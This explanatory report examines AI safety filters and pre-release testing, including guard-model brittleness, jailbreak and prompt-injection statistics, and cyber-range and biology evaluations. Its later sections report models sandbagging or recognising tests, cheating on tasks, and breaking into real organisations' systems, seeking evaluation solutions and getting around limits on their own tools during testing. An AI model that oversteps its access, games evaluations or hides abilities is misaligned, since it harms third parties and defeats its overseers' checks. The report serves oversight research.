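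Ray tested two filters that score each tool call before it runs, on 949 runs of a small agent in AgentDojo. The stricter filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. On the office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a filter, completion fell from 26% to 16%. The lighter filter blocked 12% of calls and barely reduced task completion, but the drop in successful attacks, from 45 to 30, could have been due to chance.

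Software can enforce a daily spending cap, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission, by keeping track of spending and permissions, with no need for judgement. Ray recommends enforcing such rules exactly and saving the fallible classifier for questions like whether an email contains personal data. But somebody has to write each rule in advance, and the rules don't change what the model tries to do. Cartagena and Teixeira found that controls enforced while the agent ran reduced information leaks in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

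### A changed context

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers. For example, a company's help desk might attach five pages of its handbook. A guard model that receives the question and documents together may give a different result than it would for the question alone, even when the documents are harmless.

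*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and attached the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia to each. Three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as guards judged every query with and without the passages. For the output check, eight language models, including the two from OpenAI, wrote 54,179 replies, and the guards judged each reply with and without the passages in the accompanying request.

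Verdicts flipped in 10.9% of the input checks on average, and in 8.4% of the output checks. Of the input flips, 72% went from right to wrong. The replies had no labels, so the researchers judged a sample of 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable model as an input filter, with 24% of verdicts flipping, but the most stable of the three Llama Guards as an output filter, so stability in one role doesn't guarantee stability in the other.

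The length of the added context explains little of the effect, since one passage caused most of it and increasing the number to ten added little. Randomly chosen passages still flipped verdicts, though somewhat less often for most of the guards. Letting the guards reason for longer or warning them about the added context helped only slightly. Nobody had chosen the passages to mislead the guards, so these errors can occur without an attacker.

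An operator can avoid most of the problem on the input side by having the guard check the user's question alone, before the documents are attached. But this check can't find anything harmful in the documents, such as an instruction planted by an attacker. Checking the documents separately would restore some of that protection, but it would require another classifier run for each one and could still miss harm that arises only when a question and a document are combined.

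### Harms that no policy names

A classifier can work as designed and still miss a harm if neither its policy nor its training examples covered that kind of harm.

Developers leave some harms out of a filter deliberately. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 don't cover fraud without a technical element, cheating in games or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it doesn't regard others as harmful. Developers also miss harms because they didn't think of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, write that developers still find it difficult to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for the range of real uses.

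A policy can also fall out of date while its wording stays the same. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not flaws that only it could find. To show how this distinction shifts over time, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it just before then would have given attackers something new, whereas today every security scanner detects it. No classifier can tell from the request alone whether other models could also find a flaw.

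Published error rates don't reveal which harms a filter's policy omits. Researchers calculate the miss rate from examples labelled harmful under that policy, so an omitted harm never counts as a miss.

People can help by looking for misuse that the filters weren't built to find. Anthropic lists this as a separate task from writing and enforcing policy. Once they find a new harm, an operator using a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can add a rule against it within a day. But they usually find it only after it has happened, by examining users' conversations. The alternative, a catch-all rule against anything suspicious, brings back the false positives.

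### Acts that start with the model

Filters were developed mainly to defend against users who want something harmful. But an agent can also take a harmful step that nobody requested, such as deleting files to make room while it tidies a folder. The request is innocent, and the reply may be too, for example if it only reports that the folder is now tidy. This sort of problem led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

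Account monitoring and identity checks don't help here, because the user has done nothing wrong. A filter has to compare the action with what the user authorised, and models varied widely in this ability in a test by Ray. The test used 123 pairs of cases with the same action and wording. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted material that the agent had read. A judge given only the action could do no better than chance. Given the full context, a very small model scored every pair as a tie, a somewhat larger one rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 15 pairs and tied on the rest, and a 7-billion-parameter model got 116 right.

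That is encouraging, but the pairs were artificially clean. In real work, users rarely spell out everything they permit, so a strict filter will stop many steps they would have approved, and asking them each time defeats much of the purpose of an agent. Blocking a call can also send the agent down a different path, where an attack succeeds. When Ray reran 389 of the AgentDojo cases with the stricter filter, 34 attacks that had succeeded now failed, but 5 that had failed now succeeded for this reason. Giving an agent fewer permissions avoids some of these decisions but makes it less useful.

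### What an imperfect filter still does

A filter with all these gaps can still discourage misuse. Most people who ask for something harmful won't spend weeks looking for a way around a refusal, and those who do leave traces. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter flags each step of a ten-step attack with probability 0.2. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10, or about 89%. The filter would miss four steps out of five but still expose most such attacks, provided that somebody follows up the flags.

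Some evidence suggests that attackers' repeated attempts can help a developer detect them. Six people with full knowledge of how Brown and colleagues' monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as the divided attacks it was built for, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same attempt, even under new user names. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries at slipping instructions past a model's safeguards succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a developer would have many failed attempts to notice.

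Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak rates as less serious if it works on only a few tasks, takes skill to turn into an attack or is hard to discover. On this view, a filter achieves much of its purpose if it forces attackers to rely on narrow, laborious jailbreaks.

The argument applies to some attackers more than others. The weak assumption in the arithmetic above is that each step is flagged independently, because a careful attacker disguises every step in the same way, and then either all the steps raise a flag or none does. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it. In its September 2026 report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic says that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which had stricter safeguards.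 The safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers may also have found the less protected models good enough, or the activity may have gone undetected.

Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can switch to a model without filters, while defenders inside an organisation often have to use the approved model and put up with its refusals. Deterrence works only on people who intend harm, so it can't stop a guard model from changing its verdict because of a Wikipedia passage, or an agent from deleting files its user wanted to keep.

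## What can testing before release establish?

Filters let some harmful requests through, so a developer needs a capability evaluation to learn how much damage the model could do in response to those requests, and a safeguard test to learn how hard the filters are to get past.

### From a threat to a decision

Developers test for specific threats because "Is this model safe?" is too vague to test. They choose a threat, such as a model that breaks into well-protected computer systems by itself, and set a capability threshold at which they would take the threat seriously. OpenAI calls its highest threshold for cyberattacks Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

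In the summer of 2026, OpenAI evaluated the capabilities of its model Astra before releasing it. SecurityWeek reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and found two previously unknown flaws by itself during another evaluation. OpenAI preliminarily concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's capabilities had reached the Critical level. It expanded its safeguard testing and delayed the release, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August. In OpenAI's own safeguard testing, Astra declined 91.5% of jailbreak attempts related to cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The version that OpenAI eventually released to the public had protections against cyber misuse.

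Days after announcing Astra's delay, OpenAI also offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that permits more cybersecurity work than the public one.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment. OpenAI's definition has no number for "many" systems and no exact standard for a well-protected one, so people at the company have to decide whether a set of scores meets it. They also have to decide what to do with an unclear result. OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason for extra protection. A developer that waited for proof could have released the same model on the same evidence without that protection, and would have had little incentive to test it thoroughly.

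### Why one test is not enough

A capability can be weak or strong, and so can the filters around it, which gives four combinations.

| | Weak filters | Strong filters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capability | Little danger now, but the same filters would fail a more capable successor | Little danger, even if the filters fail |
| Strong capability | Dangerous to release | Acceptable only while the filters hold and the weights stay secret |

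Both tests are needed to place a model in this table. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) showed this with four models from 2024.

The four models were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had no access to versions without filters, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

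o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they answered only 55% and 45% of the questions correctly. Testing only knowledge or only compliance would therefore have missed differences between the models. If someone had stolen the weights of the three models with low compliance, o1 would have been the most useful to a would-be poisoner. Bowen and colleagues used cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary, so the study illustrates a method but doesn't establish whether the models are safe.

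At the time, most companies reported only one of the two kinds of result. OpenAI reported both for Astra, but it designed the tests and chose what to publish.

### Who runs the tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports one contractor's evaluation, which tested the model against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, the top tier. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human ratings of difficulty are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

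Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests both capabilities and safeguards, and studied more than 30 leading systems in roughly its first two years. Its American counterpart was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both have worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how outside testers at CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. At first they thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but did this red-teaming on the released version, so the test protected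 later users more than the first ones.

The American body has since lost much of its public role. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems perform. Two former officials told the news agency that a White House office had asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

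### The American scheme of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

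The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft, which the president did not sign, allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order rules out compulsory licences or approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the government finds.

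The White House met its deadline of August 1 but did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin using them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found little change. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive".

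There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a developer could train a model on published test questions, and a detailed test of attack skills might teach attackers something. But those reasons don't explain why the public can't know which models the government has tested, or in general terms what a model has to do to count as covered. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what it means for a model to have gone through the scheme. The government's benchmarks also concern cyber capabilities, so a good result would imply nothing about biological weapons or wrong medical advice.

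Two developments could change this. A bill introduced in November 2026, the American AI Security Act, would make NSA review compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reviews would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety.

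### Does the model help a beginner?

Many capability evaluations score a model's answers to questions but don't measure whether a person could use those answers. A randomised trial can measure this directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public trial of this kind.

They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, although any refusal training was still in their weights.

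The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together approximate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus.

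Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) managed all three. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

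Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, the easiest of the three central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also further along at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

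Records of what participants did help explain why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

The trial justifies the conclusion that mid-2025 models didn't turn many beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but not that they gave no help. It doesn't cover later models or people with training, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

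The result does not fit easily with the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which says AI has helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The cell culture results are partly consistent with that claim, but the results for the full sequence do not support it.

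A trial like this is also too slow for most release decisions. This one took eight weeks in the laboratory, nearly twice the 30 days in the American scheme, and the paper appeared six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, and the organisers had to add them.

### Can the model break into a company?

AISI tests cyber capabilities on ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which has weak defences and a planted route for the attacker. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

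AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has much stronger protections and no planted route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

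AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which each model started with a computer on the network and no passwords, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research systems. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run cut short by an unrelated technical fault. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

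The conditions matter a good deal here. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off.
- Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI was watching for an intruder or responding to one.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates.
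- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A mistake in the setup of a router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.

AISI's own checks had missed the router mistake, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Because of the mistake, the models began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. That undermines any claim that they can break into such a network from outside, but not the finding that they can take it over once they have a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

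AISI regards the result as a minimum, because better tools or a larger budget might have achieved more. This is reasonable for the models' technical skill, but not for the damage they would do in the world, where defenders respond and the public versions have filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, given how poorly many companies protect themselves.

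Although both are capability evaluations, the Zero Energy test is much stronger evidence than the biology trial. A success shows that a model can do something, while a failure to find an effect has many possible explanations, including too few participants, poor elicitation or a model that recognised the test and held back.

Testing with the filters off also carries a risk. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. AISI reports that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026.

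### What a clean result proves

Safeguard tests often aim to show that something doesn't happen, and the arithmetic of such tests is unforgiving. Suppose a tester sends a model n harmful requests and the filters stop all of them. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

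(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million similar requests |
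|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

Even 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with 100,000 failures in 100 million similar requests. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests on average would complete 3,000 trials without a failure about three times in four.

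One failure in the 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A test with one failure is much more useful to the developer than a test with none, because it provides an example to fix.

The same reasoning applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate under AISI's conditions is about 22%. The 3/n shortcut gives 25%, which is slightly too high because the shortcut is accurate only when the number of runs, n, is fairly large.

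The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and in test sets they often aren't. A tester who sends 30 different requests 100 times each has 3,000 trials. But if the filters treat each request the same way every time, only 30 of those trials are independent, and the bound is about 10%. The bound also assumes that the grader notices every failure and that the test requests resemble what users will send. A developer can come close to meeting that last condition for ordinary users by sampling real conversations, but not for attackers.

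### When someone is looking for the failure

Suppose a filter fails on one harmful request in 1,000, a rate that 3,000 trials without a failure can only just rule out. An attacker sending requests at random would have an even chance of getting through at least once after about 700 attempts, and a 95% chance after 3,000. A determined group could easily send that many with software. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on just one of Anthropic's classifier systems.

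Even at Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for jailbreak attempts, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. Real attackers do better than this because they reuse requests that work instead of choosing at random, and the failure rate on those requests can approach 100% until the developer notices. A failure rate measured on a fixed set of requests doesn't account for this reuse.

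For this reason, testers often measure how much effort an attack takes. The British government's press release says that AISI's red-teamers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

But the effort needed to break safeguards depends on who is attacking and what tools they have, and it can fall suddenly. In February 2026, two months after the press release, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer whose safeguards had earlier withstood several hours of attack by skilled humans would have had to test them again, even though its model had not changed.

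## Why do release tests miss problems that appear later?

Many problems that turn up after a release were already in the model when the developer tested it, but the test didn't show them. A new attack tool can also make a good test result out of date.

### Measuring the wrong thing

On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations. The company acknowledged that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

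Anthropic's main complaint is about the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model can get a perfect score by refusing everything, including questions from a hospital's security team or from someone in a crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details. A grader that looks only for refusals could mark that answer as a failure. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it asks the same of outside researchers applying for its grants.

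Tests that send one message and grade one reply also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes Anthropic's example of a user who asks a series of questions to plan a romance scam, claiming to help a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user is targeting vulnerable people. Cisco, the networking company, attacked 15 closed models in research published in May 2026. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and attacks over several turns succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of attack.

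Anthropic's remedy is to have one AI model play the user and react to what the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its replies in the conversation is inappropriate. For example, a model that handled 98% of messages well would get through a ten-message conversation without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.98^10), even if the later messages were no harder than the first. Anthropic thinks they are harder, because people escalate gradually.

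Small design choices can also change scores, such as the order of the answer options or the use of open questions instead of multiple-choice ones. AI graders may pass a reply that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning. They may also favour long replies or models from their own developer. And a model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

Developers can repair most of these faults by checking AI graders against human experts, writing new questions and reporting the statistical uncertainty. It is harder to show that a score is closely related to the harm the test is meant to predict. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that the biology tests AI companies use give only limited evidence about whether a model could help an amateur develop a biological weapon, arguably because they leave out the physical obstacles. Epoch AI still thought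 Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections, because the results made the danger plausible. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial included some of the physical work but took too long to guide a release.

### Drawing out too little

Even a test of the right ability will underestimate it if the testers use the model badly. They may leave out a tool the model needs, let it give up early, or reject a correct answer because of its formatting. Users quickly fix such mistakes after release.

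Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compares two testers' results for the same model. Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both ran the model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the same part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

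Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this is because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, and acknowledges there may be a good reason for it, but objects that Anthropic didn't give one.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. The higher score better reflects what users can get from the model when they can tell good results from bad ones and try again.

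Stein-Perlman also describes a set of cyber tasks on which Meta's testers scored 5% and other researchers scored 100% with better elicitation. Meta was still right that the model didn't have dangerous cyber skills, but its test could not have supported that conclusion.

Developers have known about the problem for years and still run into it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic tested in early 2026 whether that model could time harmful actions strategically, it admitted that its tests had not drawn out the model's full abilities.

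Release tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A saturated test can't show a developer how far past a threshold a model has gone. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

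### When the model recognises the test

Release tests can also miss problems because a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. It may behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Release tests may miss problems because models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a possibility Anthropic concedes it can't rule out. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a limitation headed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that the company's ways of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more consistently than it can detect. Models may also understand better than researchers think how closely people are monitoring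 them. A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because a person told it to, to improve its own chances of deployment, or to get lighter monitoring.

A model may score low on a dangerous task because it can't do the task or because it is hiding that it can, and another test of the same kind won't show which. Researchers therefore read the reasoning that models write before answering. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review found many cases of the model cheating on tasks, so the method does detect some kinds of misbehaviour.

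Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 and had a model check them for sandbagging. Mowshowitz objects that this relies on Opus 4.6 writing down its intention. Anthropic answers that a model is unlikely to sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it. That argument is reasonable for today's models, but it gets weaker as models get better at keeping their plans out of their written reasoning. If such a search found nothing, the 3/n bound would apply only to sandbagging that shows in the text.

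Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. After several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic simulated one of the situations and ran two newer models in it, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier model, though still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. Before every harmful action, the model had stated that its surroundings were simulated, so perhaps neither would have done the same to a real company. But a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. In the original incidents, the testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but the systems were real.

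In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developer's intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence did.

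Limited ability is the only reason for reassurance that disappears as models improve, which matters for every later model. The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Redwood Research, another non-profit, makes a similar argument about the whole field, saying that today's capability evaluations don't strongly support developers' claims that they would have noticed hidden misbehaviour.

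Anthropic responds to this problem by making its tests more realistic, with scenarios drawn from real internal transcripts. It also gathers evidence that doesn't depend on how realistic a test is, mainly by monitoring models in use.

### Changes after the test

Release tests can miss problems that appear when people use a model under conditions the developers didn't test. In February 2026, Anthropic tried a new kind of test in which Claude clicked and typed in ordinary programs through a graphical interface. Opus 4.6 produced instructions for a chemical weapon in a spreadsheet and kept accounts for a criminal gang, as The Decoder reports in *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. Such misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5, already on the market, gave similar results in the same tests. Axios, in *Claude could be misused for "heinous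 crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the models helped "in small ways".

A single setting can greatly change how well a model resists attack. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, from Help Net Security, reports that turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks over several turns roughly in half, by more than 40 percentage points. The Cisco researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed such variation. A buyer who read a score for one setting and used the other would have been badly misinformed.

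Updates can also change a model's behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The filters around a model can also stop working as the developer believes they do. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, then raised its rating of the past risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

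Developers should test more of the most popular configurations, but they can't test every configuration. A product with ten features that users can switch on or off has 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take about three million trials. Developers have to guess which combinations matter, and before February 2026 few people at Anthropic seem to have guessed that a spreadsheet would matter.

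### Harm before release

Car makers crash-test a new car before they sell it, and this works because a car in a factory can't hurt its future buyers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI systems can cause harm before release, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent it. Somebody can steal the weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse an unreleased model, and a model working as an agent inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training.

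METR considers release tests probably necessary, but it also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast what the next model will be able to do. It particularly emphasizes securing the model's weights, because a company can withdraw a model from its users or staff, but stopping training does not remove the risk of theft.

In January 2025 this was largely an argument about the future. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. According to Kumari, the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to obtain its solutions. OpenAI later found related behaviour, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of tools, in a training run that had contributed to the model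 involved. It did not conclude that the models knew they were in a test. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on August 18 OpenAI said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

Anthropic searched its records of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring used in its released products, but still had their safety training.

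A fourth case came to light only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them while assembling material for METR. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had released that model without knowing about it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that an automated scan had picked out and found nothing else as severe.

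In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a longer list of smaller incidents. Models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted real forms, accessed data that required a fee, or got around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

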